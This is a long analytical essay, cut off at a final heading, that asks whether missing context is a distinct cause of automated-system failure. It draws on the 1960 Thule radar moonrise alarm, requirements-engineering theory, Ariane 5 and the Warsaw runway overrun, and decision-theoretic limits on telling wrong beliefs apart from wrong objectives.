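# Is missing context a separate cause of failure in automated systems, or a form of misspecification or software defect?

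## Four explanations for a failure of automation

An automated system takes in data, applies rules to it and then acts, or prompts people to act, without anyone working through each case. When such a system does harm, the three familiar explanations are that its makers gave it the wrong goal, its code has a bug, or somebody manipulated it. People also often say that the system lacked context, meaning that it acted without some fact that would have changed the decision. This fourth explanation may describe a separate cause, or it may be a looser way of stating one of the other three. A false alarm from the Cold War shows why it is hard to tell which.

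### The moonrise at Thule

On 5 October 1960 a radar station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station belonged to the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of northern radars that the US Air Force was building to give at least 15 minutes' notice of an attack. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith describes an informal conference that met at once to assess the threat. A massive attack seemed very unlikely because international tension was not especially high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Nobody launched a counter-attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals back to earth, which the designers had not predicted. Smith argues that even a formal proof of the program's correctness would not have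 caught the problem.

According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an internal study for the Air Force's Air Defense Command, each search radar at Thule swept two fan-shaped beams back and forth, at 3.5 and 7 degrees of elevation. The radar gave the computer an object's bearing, distance, elevation, course and speed, which the computer used to estimate a missile trajectory. A radar calculates distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. The moon's echo took 2.6 seconds to return, and by then the transmitter had sent more pulses, so the equipment could match an old echo to a recent pulse and calculate too short a distance. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* says the echoes looked exactly like those of much nearer missiles on the screens. The alarm reached level five, the highest at the time, at the Colorado headquarters of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command.

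Smith's account makes the reason people disbelieved the alarm seem more certain than it is. Ray says NORAD staff treated the report as false because no predictions of impact followed. Time's *Actuals*, describing a television re-creation of the night, likewise reports that the computers showed no point of origin or impact. Stone and Banner (2000), in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, credit an Air Force captain at the site, who suspected a malfunction, switched off the transmitter in the sector raising the alarms and saw the echoes stop. They also date the event to 6 September. The Khrushchev story did circulate early. Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), a Hungarian-American newspaper, reported that Roy Slemon, the Canadian air marshal in charge of NORAD that day, asked where Khrushchev was.

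These accounts can all be partly true. But Smith relied on a 1972 book that drew on press reports, while Ray worked from the contractor's final report and the command's own histories, so Ray is probably the better guide to why NORAD stood down. That slightly weakens the story as an example of people correcting a machine with knowledge it lacked, because the missing impact predictions were part of the machine's own output, and a stricter rule inside the machine could in principle have used them. A rule could also have used the moon's slow rise, since it took 20 minutes to climb from the lower beam to the upper, and Ray puts a missile's entire flight at 33 to 46 minutes. But the machine contained no information about Khrushchev's whereabouts or the moon.

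### What went wrong, told four ways

One explanation is *objective misspecification*, in which the goal, score or rule given to the system differs from what its makers, or the people it affects, wanted. On this view, the Air Force wanted warning of missile attacks but got a machine that warned of large objects rising over the horizon in a certain part of the sky, and the alarm did that correctly. Wright (2015) comes close to this explanation in *The Moon and Nuclear War* when he writes that the radar correctly assessed that something big was coming over the horizon in the right place for a Soviet attack. The explanation is appealing because it covers so many cases, but that also makes it hard to refute. Whenever a system does something nobody wanted, one can say that somebody failed to write down what they did want.

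A *software defect*, or bug, is a failure of the program to do what its specification says. The best evidence for one here is the Air Force's requirement of November 1957, which, as Ray reports, called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena and aspire to 100 per cent reliability. A system that reported a nuclear attack when the moon rose seems not to meet that requirement. But the moon is neither a meteor nor an atmospheric phenomenon, and Time's profile of the project's head says that the radars "worked up to every specification" and that on this night "they worked too well". The profile is friendly, which weakens it somewhat as evidence. Still, Smith recounts a clearer departure from design in another American warning system, where a faulty chip put random digits into the count of Soviet missiles. That was a hardware fault, but nobody has described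 any comparable departure from design in the radars at Thule.

The station was also unfinished. The original plan included tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms. A funding ceiling kept them out of the first phase, and work on Thule's single tracking radar began only in the month of the alarm. The missing radar was not a software defect, but one could reasonably blame the budget rather than a gap in the designers' understanding of the sky.

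*Adversarial exploitation* means that someone deliberately arranges inputs or conditions so that the system acts to their advantage or to others' harm. Its proponents can point out that a weakness may cause no harm for years until an opponent looks for it, after which the opponent, rather than chance, decides when the system fails. In *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) judged that an enemy could spoof, black out or attack BMEWS, though they added that the interference might itself be a sign of attack. Nobody arranged the moonrise at Thule, so this explanation does not fit that failure. If a Soviet transmitter had fed the radar similar echoes, the failure would count as exploitation of the same weakness.

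The remaining explanation is *context ignorance*: when the system acts, it cannot use a fact about the situation that shows the harmful action to be wrong by the system's own objective. At Thule, the missing fact was that the object on that bearing was the moon. The system's purpose, to warn of attack, was right, and an alarm about the moon was a mistake by that purpose. The program may also have followed its specification exactly.

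The repairs partly fit this reading. Stone and Banner describe a proposal from the main contractor, the Radio Corporation of America, that removed most of the false alarms from moon echoes. An engineer from Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT research centre that had helped to design BMEWS, then realized that changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds would remove them all. That interval is shorter than the round trip to the moon, so a lunar echo returns after the radar has changed frequency. The engineers gave the system a way to separate distant echoes from near ones without changing its purpose. However, someone who favours the defect explanation could call this a bug fix, and the repair can't settle the argument because it changed the equipment as well as the information. A better test would repeat the same decision with only the missing fact added.

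The definition requires a particular fact rather than more general background. Khrushchev's presence in New York made an attack improbable but did not identify the echo, and other true background could have made an attack seem more likely. Amerikai Magyar Szó noted in 1961 that the false alarm would have been more credible if Khrushchev had been working from a blast shelter. Wright has the same concern about an alarm during a crisis. Officers who knew more about world politics but did not know that the moon could return a radar echo might have been more dangerous than officers who knew neither.

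### Narrow models and the authority to act

Every machine lacks nearly every fact about the world, so a missing fact is not in itself a failure. Smith explains that a model that left nothing out would be useless. A program that sets drug doses, for example, has to represent the patient's weight but can ignore the patient's taste in music. Omissions can cause trouble because the program acts in the real world, which includes everything its model leaves out. Smith gives the example of traffic lights triggered by detectors under the road, which respond to metal and often miss bicycles because they contain too little of it. Smith also once saw the cross traffic get a green light while a slow tractor was only halfway across the junction, because the timing assumed a faster vehicle.

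A traffic light of that sort is a small example of a *narrow-model system*, an automated system that acts on a small set of inputs and assumptions and has no access to most facts that bear on the effects of its actions. The definition includes acting because a narrow model that only produces a report for someone to read can be wrong without hurting anybody. When the system's output is an action, whatever the model leaves out directly affects the result.

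In 1960, BMEWS had the narrow model but very little of the authority. Stone and Banner explain that command staff had to confirm an alert by telephone with the radar site before it could go to the President and the bomber force. According to a press report on a later false alarm, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, even bombers already in the air would have turned back unless they received another order, and leaders would have had at least two hours to look for other signs of an attack. Wainstein and colleagues note that commanders could launch bombers on a warning and recall them, but could not recall missiles. Wright estimates that a president with land-based missiles on alert would have perhaps ten minutes to decide.

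By 1985, when Smith was writing, there were proposals for systems in which computers would make launch decisions in seconds, too quickly for anyone to consider a fact such as Khrushchev's whereabouts. Such a system could have as much information as the one at Thule, but nobody would be able to supply a missing fact before the launch. Human involvement doesn't guarantee safety either. Smith cites the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where operators did not respond as the design required. Much more ordinary systems now act directly on few inputs. Trading programs place orders, ranking algorithms determine what millions of people see, and benefits software can stop a payment, often before anyone with wider knowledge has looked.

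### Missing from the machine, or missing from everyone

"The system didn't know" can describe two different conditions. *Design-time ignorance* means that the builders did not know a fact about the world or were wrong about it. *Run-time ignorance* means that the running system lacks a fact about the case it is handling, whether or not its builders or operators know it.

Thule involved both. Many people already knew that the moon reflects radio waves when the system was being designed, although Wright calls the moon a problem that no one had considered at that stage. IEEE's *How Diana touched the moon* describes how US Army engineers detected radar echoes from the rising moon in January 1946, using an antenna that they could not tilt above the horizon. They were working under a Pentagon directive to find ways of detecting ballistic missiles. People closer to the project also knew by June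 1959, when, according to Stone and Banner, the Millstone Hill radar site in Massachusetts sent a recorded greeting from President Eisenhower to the Canadian prime minister by bouncing it off the moon. Millstone's radar was the development model for the BMEWS trackers, and the laboratory that ran it was studying meteors and the aurora as sources of false alarms.

The institution knew that the moon reflects radio some sixteen months before the alarm, but nobody had inferred that this radar was powerful enough for the moon to set it off. The failure was therefore a wrong assumption rather than a gap in science, which affects how much blame the builders deserve. The labels can also easily shift. If somebody had made that inference in 1958 and written the moon into the specification, the same alarm two years later would have been an ordinary bug.

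Run-time ignorance can occur even when the builders have the relevant knowledge. In 1979 an operator mistakenly loaded a computer with a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack, and that computer took over automatically when the main machine ran into trouble. Smith writes that for some tense moments people took the simulation for the real thing. The organisation already knew that training tapes contain simulated attacks, but that information did not accompany the data. One could also call this operator error, and the two descriptions are compatible.

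### The question

Can context ignorance cause harm when the objective is right, the code meets its specification and nobody is attacking the system? If so, can anyone show that it has done so in real cases? The Thule alarm is a poor test of either question, because it led to no attack and the wording of the 1957 requirement leaves room to argue about what the system was supposed to do.

Whether missing context is a separate cause of failure determines which repairs are worthwhile. If it is, the harm will still happen even if efforts to improve objectives, code and security succeed, and the remedy is to give the system the missing fact or remove its authority to act without it. If missing context is only another name for a bad specification or a bug, existing testing methods and liability rules already cover it, and a new category would mostly help the people responsible make their mistake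 sound less serious.

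## Separating the program, the specification and the facts it assumes

The dispute over Thule is hard to settle partly because "specification" can mean what the Air Force wanted to happen in the world, or what the radar station had to do with its signals. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who worked on the theory of software development, separated these meanings and added the facts about the world that connect them. According to Zave, their scheme grew out of a joint 1992 paper and matured in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). The scheme makes the question about missing context more precise, because most of the competing explanations locate the failure in different parts of that connection.

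### What a machine can sense

Zave writes that for requirements the environment is "the only thing", meaning that a requirement describes the world, not the machine. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which takes its definitions from the 1997 paper, sorts statements by grammatical mood. Indicative statements describe the environment as it would be without or in spite of the machine, while optative statements describe it as people would like it to be because of the machine.

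A *requirement* (R) is an optative statement of what the customer wants. A *domain assumption* (D) is indicative, so its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone builds the machine. A *specification* (S) is also optative, but programmers must be able to implement it directly, so it can mention only inputs the machine can sense and outputs it can produce. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a review of the field's research, still cites Zave and Jackson on the danger of vague or abstract terms.

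Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, uses a locked building to show why D is needed. The owners want only authorised people to get in, which is R. A machine can't detect whether someone has authority, but it can detect typed characters and work a lock. S might therefore require the machine to unlock the door when, and only when, someone types a valid password. This connects to authority only if the designers also assume D, which is that the owners give passwords to authorised people, who remember them and keep them secret.

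Zave and Jackson's condition for a finished design is

D, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from D and S together. The program, P, must then satisfy S. If it does, and if D is true, the owners get what they asked for. Suppose a stranger comes to the door. By D the stranger has no valid password, and by S the door stays locked, so R holds.

This holds only if the stranger can't climb in through a window. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) lists similar assumptions for a coin-operated park turnstile: the fence must be too tall to jump and too deep to burrow under, the power must stay on, and the coin box must never fill up. Designers can easily leave such assumptions unwritten because they seem obvious.

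### How the door can fail

The simplest failure is a software defect, in which the program P does not satisfy its specification S. For example, if P compares only the first four characters of each password, a wrong password with the same first four characters as the right one will open the door.

In objective misspecification, the owners write down an R that differs from what they want, so the door can satisfy R and still do harm. For example, if someone collapses inside, the door keeps the paramedics out because nobody has authorised them. Every assumption about passwords is true, the program satisfies S, and R holds because only authorised people got in.

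D fails when the same door is installed in a care home. In Easterbrook's example, the residents can't remember their passwords, so they share them. A resident can then type a neighbour's password and enter a room she has no right to enter. R was right and the program satisfied S, but the assumption that people keep their passwords to themselves was false. Context ignorance belongs here in the scheme, because the door has no access to the identity of the person typing, which is the fact that would have made unlocking wrong by the door's own objective.

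The builders may have known about such residents. Easterbrook points out that designers sometimes assume things they know can be false to keep the design simple, and in doing so they restrict where people should use the system. A door sold only for offices would lack the same fact in a care home, even if its makers knew about such residents.

In an office where people normally keep passwords secret, a thief might phone an employee, pretend to be from technical support and ask for one. D would be true until the thief made it false. The formula doesn't distinguish this case from the care home, because it doesn't include who made a premise false or why. A thief could also exploit the four-character defect, and D might stay true throughout. Adversarial exploitation is therefore less a separate break in the chain than a way of causing or finding one. The same repair can also work against both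 accidents and attacks. Easterbrook mentions sensors that could detect whether anyone is really waiting for a lift, which would cut wasted journeys whether people pressed the wrong button by mistake or out of malice.

A system can also fail because S does not guarantee R, even though R is right, D is true and the program satisfies S. Easterbrook's wording of the specification is that when the user enters a valid password, the computer will unlock the door. Read literally, this does not require the computer to keep the door locked at other times, so a program that left it unlocked all day would comply. Easterbrook plainly means more than that, but a designer who gave the sentence to a literal-minded contractor would have made a mistake in reasoning, without lacking any fact about the building or the people in it.

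Godfrey and colleagues make the same point with a numerical example of a level crossing. The specification requires the gate to start lowering when a train is 200 metres away, and the gate takes 10 seconds to come down, so the design works only for trains slower than 20 metres a second. A train travelling at 30 metres a second reaches the crossing in less than seven seconds, before the gate is down. If the designers knew that trains pass at that speed, most people would call the failure a bug, but it is a design error that fits none of the four explanations.

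These failures are easier to tell apart in an invented example than after a real accident. When R does not follow from D and S, Godfrey and colleagues say, the requirement may be wrong or unreasonable, the system may do too little, or the designers may have assumed too little about the environment. The designers can weaken R, strengthen S or add to D, and logic alone does not favour any of these repairs. For example, a visitor might slip in behind an employee. If the designers had relied on an unwritten assumption that only one person would enter each time the door unlocked, D contained a false statement. If they had never considered that someone might follow an employee in, S was too weak for the premises they had. The same event could therefore be context ignorance or a design error, depending on what the designers were thinking.

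### What a correctness proof leaves out

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program P satisfies a formal specification S. Smith argues that such a proof shows much less than the word "correctness" suggests. The program and the specification are both descriptions in terms of some model, and the proof shows that they are compatible, which Smith calls "relative consistency". His example is a program that must split a number C into A and B so that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is no use to anyone who wanted 2 and 7. If the specification is changed to rule out 1, the next version of the program might return −1 and −14.

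The specification there fails to capture what its author wanted, but no fact about the world is missing. Smith's larger argument does concern the world, and he places the model between it and the computer. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs and descriptions correspond to a model, but in 1985 nobody had a theory of how a model corresponds to the world, and Smith thought that systems commonly fail at that point. Simulation can't solve this problem, because engineers build simulations from models too. Jackson was still asking in July 2020, in the mailing-list discussion *Correctness by Construction*, whether "correctness" is a proper word for artifacts in the physical world.

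Smith also explains why nobody can write down D completely. A contract for a refrigerator might require an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees. If the refrigerator fails to meet this with a running toaster inside it, or in outer space, everyone will blame the way it was used. People reading a contract fill in such conditions from common sense, which programs in 1985 did not have.

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replies that Smith claims too much. Some programs only have to compute a mathematical function, and a proof can establish that such a program does what its users want, provided that the hardware works. Where people operate the system, designers can state that it will behave as required if the operators follow their instructions. Ladkin also borrows the philosopher George Berkeley's argument against John Locke. If people could examine only their models and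 never the world, they could not tell whether a model resembled the world, and the model would be useless. They must therefore have some direct access to the world, and may then be able to describe it in a specification without relying on a model.

The argument from Berkeley does not resolve the door or radar case. Ladkin accepts that nobody can precisely establish whether a missile warning system matches its users' intentions, and calls requirements "the logical weak point". But the argument does correct an overly pessimistic reading of Smith. A designer can't prove that people in a care home keep their passwords secret, but can visit one and watch what they do. Godfrey and colleagues likewise distinguish proving things about a model, which is mathematics, from showing that the model is correct, which takes evidence.

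Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted the specification to act as a "firewall" between the "correctness problem" of how to build something that meets the specification and the "pleasantness problem" of whether people would like the result. That division is too coarse to show whether an owner's mistaken wish differs from a designer's mistaken belief about passwords, because both count as failures of pleasantness. Zave and Jackson's scheme allows the question to arise because D has its own place there. Jackson rejects the firewall because software and the world around it interact too closely for a formal specification to separate them cleanly. That seems to me to count somewhat against neat uses of the 1997 formula as well.

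### Leveson's control loop

Nancy Leveson, who works on system safety at MIT, describes software that controls physical processes as part of a feedback loop in her 2020 Communications of the ACM column, *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* A controller, either a person or a computer, compares the state of a process with its goals and sends commands to actuators, which act on the process. Sensors then report the result to the controller. The controller chooses its commands using a model of the process, so it can issue a command that suits the modelled state but is dangerous in the real one. For example, if an aircraft's software registers a stall that is not happening, its attempt to recover can endanger the aircraft.

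Leveson's *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements* describes a chemical reactor in which catalyst must not be present unless cooling water is flowing through a condenser. The goal is correct, and so is the rule that the water valve must be fully open before the catalyst valve opens. The danger arises if the software's model shows the water valve as open when it is shut. Leveson's diagram of possible causes lists missing feedback, delayed feedback and inaccurate measurement separately from flaws in the control algorithm, so engineers who follow it look for missing facts and bad rules in different places.

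D differs from a process model because designers state D as a standing claim, for instance that the sensor reads "open" only when the valve is open, while the process model changes from moment to moment. If the claim is false, the designers' mistake will sometimes leave the software with the wrong valve position at run time.

Leveson writes that an incorrect process model is the most common cause of accidents that stem from unsafe control actions. She also writes that almost all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. She says she has seen hundreds of software-related accidents over 40 years, and none involved faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe.

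Both claims rest on her reading of accident reports, and she gives no tally of causes or rule for classifying a case. The accidents mostly involve physical systems. Engineers often check the code in such systems more thoroughly than ordinary business software, so coding errors may cause a smaller share of the accidents there. The losses at the trading firm Knight Capital are a possible counterexample from outside that field.

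The phrase "correct, complete, and safe" also makes the claim about requirements hard to refute. Easterbrook holds that specifications are always imperfect. If no real requirements are complete, no accident can be traced to bad code that implements complete ones. Jackson blames software defects for the massive overdoses that the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave several patients in the 1980s, citing a 1993 work by Leveson. Yet Leveson writes that whenever someone blames the program's logic for a loss, she finds the flaw came from inadequate requirements. Jackson and Leveson could agree on every fact about the machine and still classify the accidents differently.

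Leveson's two claims are compatible because she counts "incomplete or wrong assumptions" about the controlled system as flawed requirements. Her experience is therefore good evidence that missing and mistaken facts cause many accidents, but not that they are a separate cause from bad requirements.

### Old code on a new rocket

Leveson's example of software that was safe in one place but not in another is the inertial reference system of the European rocket Ariane 4, which engineers reused in Ariane 5. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the new rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began and at a height of about 3,700 metres. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that both inertial reference systems failed simultaneously and the engine nozzles then swivelled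 to an extreme position. As This Day in Aviation notes, Ariane 5 accelerated differently from Ariane 4. Its greater horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the software had reserved for it.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement for accurate guidance data and the relevant part of the specification, S, had not changed, but an assumption about horizontal velocity was no longer true. Yet the Board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors" in the software. In ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, it advised testing with realistic input data, which would check the assumption. It also advised switching off the alignment function after lift-off and requiring sensors to keep sending their best available data, both of which would change S.

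The Board had good reason to blame the specification. The builders had overlooked a fact about the new rocket's trajectory, but the running software already had the velocity data it needed, so a better specification could have handled the large number without a new sensor. Ariane 5 is therefore a clear example of a false domain assumption, but a poor one of context ignorance.

### Is a missing fact only a bad specification?

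The main objection to a separate category is that every such system, like Ariane 5, had a bad specification. If a missing fact caused harm, the designers should have required the system to take account of it. Engineers usually repair these failures by changing the machine rather than the world, which supports the objection. Jackson describes how early pendulum clocks ran faster in winter and slower in summer. Nobody could restrict clocks to one season, so engineers developed a pendulum that compensated for temperature.

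Godfrey and colleagues take a similar view of a runway accident that looks like a plain failure of D. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa aircraft touched down lightly on a wet runway at Warsaw. The pilot could not engage reverse thrust to slow the aircraft, which overran the runway and caught fire, killing two people. In Easterbrook's simplified version, R allows reverse thrust only when the aircraft is moving on the runway, because using it in the air is dangerous. The software can't sense this movement directly, so S enables reverse thrust when sensors detect the wheels turning. Under D, the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway, but at Warsaw they slid over the water without turning. Godfrey and colleagues say that this assumption was wrong, but they still place the error in the step from requirement to specification.

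That verdict leaves out a limit on any specification that uses only the wheel sensors. When the wheels are not turning, the sensors give the same reading in the air as on a wet runway. R requires reverse thrust to be off in the air and available on the ground, but the specification must produce the same action for the same reading, so it will be wrong in one of those situations however carefully it is written. The designers can add another sensor, weaken R, or assume that the wheels always turn on the runway. The door has the same problem, because it receives the same characters from a resident and from the neighbour who borrowed her password.

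The objection therefore holds for Ariane 5, where a better rule could have used the existing inputs, but not for the simplified Warsaw case, where no such rule existed. The real Warsaw accident is less clear-cut because, according to Easterbrook, several factors contributed to it, and because airliner designers can choose among many sensors.

The assumptions (D) and the requirement (R) can also fail independently. The door that shut out the paramedics had the wrong requirement, though its assumptions were true. The Warsaw design relied on a false assumption, even though its requirement was sound. Correcting one does not correct the other, so a door changed to admit paramedics would still open for someone using a borrowed password.

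The objection also works poorly for assumptions that become false after release. Jackson (2015), in *Requirements, Behaviours and Software Engineering*, explains that the behaviour of a physical part depends on its surroundings and condition, including temperature, vibration, past overloading and maintenance. A lift motor could satisfy every assumption when engineers install it and violate one ten years later, with no change to S. Jackson says that designers can plan for different regions of a system's operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it works, but that the envelope is always restricted in some way. An objector can fairly reply that the designers should have specified an inspection date or a limit on use. That may show who was responsible, but it doesn't make the original S wrong under the conditions it was meant for.

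The two errors also call for different checks. Easterbrook asks whether the program satisfies S, whether S satisfies R given D, whether the designers found all the relevant requirements, and whether they understood the relevant facts about the domain. To check R, designers have to ask owners and users what they want, such as whether paramedics should be let in. Those conversations might never reveal what wheels do on a wet runway, which designers can find out by experiment. Easterbrook calls both checks subjective because people can disagree about facts as well as wishes. That understates the difference, since a test can settle many disagreements about how wheels behave.

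The objection still holds where the designers knew the fact, could easily have given the system access to it, and left it out. Godfrey and colleagues advise designers to consider how likely each assumption is to fail and how much harm the failure would do. Their traffic light assumes that drivers obey the law. Steel walls that popped up on red would remove the need for that assumption, but hardly anyone would pay for them. In a place with frequent power cuts, however, a backup battery that keeps the lights flashing red in every direction is a reasonable feature, and leaving it out could well count as a bad specification. How much protection to build in depends partly on what people want, so the question belongs to R as much as to D.

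The boundary between D and R can also move. "Residents keep their passwords secret" is a description, but if a manager instructs residents to do so, it becomes a requirement on a larger system that includes them. Easterbrook regards choosing that boundary as part of a systems engineer's job. A shared password can be described as either a false assumption about the door's surroundings or a failure by one part of the larger system, and both descriptions fit the facts.

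Often neither D nor R is written down. Easterbrook says that some projects never state the problem explicitly, and that the engineering standard IEEE 830 does not distinguish requirements from specifications. Investigators then have to reconstruct what the designers assumed, which gives them considerable freedom in deciding where to put the blame. Godfrey and colleagues add that for systems that learn from data, S is informal too. It may then be impossible to say exactly whether the program satisfies its specification.

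## Separating wrong beliefs from wrong objectives

Investigators who have no written requirement or assumptions to compare can look instead at the numbers behind a decision. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, treats a system as if it gave each possible state of the world a probability, scored every action in every state, and took the action with the highest expected value:

EV(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

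P(s) is the probability of state s, U(a, s) is the utility, or score, of action a in that state, and Σ means adding up over all states. A machine's "belief" here is only the P in its calculation, and its objective is the U. Context ignorance should appear as an error in P and objective misspecification as an error in U, but either error can lead to the same harmful act.

### One debt, two errors

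Suppose a benefits agency's program has to decide whether to recover money from someone the agency may have overpaid. Recovery is worth +1 if the agency did overpay and −9 if it did not. Doing nothing is worth 0 either way. Given the records the agency could have consulted, the true chance of overpayment is 0.5, so the expected value of recovery is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−9) = −4, and the program should do nothing. If it recovers the money anyway, its *regret* is 4, which is the difference in expected value between the best available action and the action taken.

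System A has the right utilities but puts the probability of overpayment at 0.95 instead of 0.5. It calculates the value of recovery as 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−9) = 0.5, so it recovers. System B has the right probability but scores a wrongful recovery at −0.5 instead of −9. It gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, so it recovers too. The claimant can't see any difference. But if someone corrects A's probability to 0.5, A stops, because its utilities now make recovery worth −4. B already uses 0.5, so it continues until someone changes its utilities.

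With the right utilities, recovery is worthwhile only if the chance of overpayment is above 0.9, whereas with B's utilities any chance above 1/3 is enough.

The result depends on which fact the investigator supplies. Suppose an official tells both systems that the agency never overpaid this particular claimant. The chance drops to 0, recovery is worth −9 to A and −0.5 to B, and both stop. B's failure then counts as both context ignorance and objective misspecification, because the missing fact would have made the act wrong even by B's own poor objective. Almost any system looks merely uninformed if the investigator supplies the final answer. It is fairer to supply only what the system could have had at the time, here the 0.5 chance, and doing so does separate A from B.

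### The same choice from different numbers

That comparison works because the example gives each system's numbers. An investigator who sees only the recovery has much less information. In A's calculation, overpayment contributes 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and no overpayment contributes 0.05 × (−9) = −0.45. A system C that uses the correct chance of 0.5, but scores a rightful recovery at 1.9 and a wrongful one at −0.9, would have the same two contributions.

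| System | Chance of overpayment | Rightful recovery | Wrongful recovery | Value of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 1 | −9 | −4 |
| A | 0.95 | 1 | −9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

A needs better information and C needs a better objective, but we can't tell them apart from this decision or from more decisions of the same kind. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) shows that replacing a belief with any other that rules out no state leaves every expected value unchanged if the utilities in each state are multiplied by the old probability divided by the new one. In the debt example, the multipliers are 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, which turn 1 and −9 into 1.9 and −0.9. The same multipliers apply to any other action the agency might add, such as recovering half the money, so A and C would still rank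 all the options alike.

New evidence may not distinguish a wrong belief from a wrong objective either. Suppose a payslip turns up that is k times as likely to exist if the agency overpaid as if it did not. If both systems follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, each multiplies its odds of overpayment by k. A's odds go from 19 to 19k, and A recovers the money if 19k is above 9. C's odds go from 1 to k, and C recovers the money if 1.9k is above 0.9. Both conditions reduce to k > 9/19, or about 0.47. So if an investigator gives a system a missing document and the system stops, that alone does not show that the original error was in the belief, because C would have stopped as well.

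Economists ran into this problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. The usual method assumes that a person values money equally in every state of the world. If they don't, they have *state-dependent utility*, and their bets no longer reveal their beliefs. Tsakas gives the example of a woman who privately thinks her paralysed husband has a 10 per cent chance of recovering. She will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. An observer who assumes she values money equally either way will conclude that she gives him a 90 per cent chance of recovering. But she values money far more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her.

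The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of choice relied on that assumption, conceded in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem "is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Some theorists think he conceded too much, because the predicted choices are the same under every version of the numbers. That is a fair answer for someone who only wants to predict what A and C will do next, but it doesn't help someone who has to repair them.

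### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

If an investigator knows that the utilities are 1 and −9, only a chance of 0.95 gives A's contributions, which rules out C. Knowing the belief would also fix the utilities, so the investigator needs to get either the belief or the utilities from another source. Savage's assumption supplies one of them for bets by people with no stake in the outcome. That assumption would be hard to defend for a debt program, whose purpose is to treat people who owe money differently from people who don't.

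Tsakas also surveys attempts to do without that assumption. Starting in 1961, the economist Jacques Drèze studied people who can influence which state comes about. In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind used hypothetical choices under stipulated probabilities, such as what someone would choose if the chance were exactly 0.5. Stipulating a probability does the same thing as correcting A's belief, and it separates A from C. If an engineer sets the chance by hand and gradually lowers it, A stops recovering at 0.9 and C stops at about 0.32. People have to imagine the stipulated chance, which makes their answers less reliable, but an engineer can overwrite a number in a program. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) also relies on hypothetical choices and adds an axiom about how preferences under different conditions fit together.

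Tsakas's own solution is to ask about something in which the person has no stake. Suppose the husband joins a drug trial with an even chance of getting a placebo. Whether he recovers or not, his wife has no further reason to care which pill he took, so her bets about the pill are reliable evidence of what she believes. If she puts the chance that he took the placebo at 25 per cent given that he recovers and 56.25 per cent given that he doesn't, she must believe he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering without the drug.

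All these methods assume that the person or system maximises expected value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which makes the problem worse. They split a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state, into a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward into the policy. All of someone's biases and mistakes go into the planner, so a false belief would go there too. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. A program that recovers money from everyone could therefore have a very bad planner and the objective of fairness, or a very good planner and the objective of causing hardship.

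The theorem allows any planner and assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so observing more behaviour can't help. No matter how the observer then acts on the inferred reward, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes the regret at least half the maximum possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't reliably identify their objective. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. One of the simplest explanations pairs a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward gives an explanation of nearly the same length with the opposite objective. These results depend on using a "reasonable" programming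 language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the explanation people would accept is longer than the silly ones. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which behaviour alone can't provide.

This is less of a problem for automated systems, because the theorem is about behaviour and an investigator can often read the code. If 0.95 and −9 are on separate lines of a program, nobody has to infer them. But many programs contain no explicit probability or utility. One example is the rule "recover if averaged income is higher than declared income", which is close to what Australia's Robodebt scheme used. An investigator can describe this rule with A's numbers or C's, and can't tell from the code which is right. Memos, emails and testimony about what the builders thought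 may be better evidence than the software.

### Why a right objective is not enough

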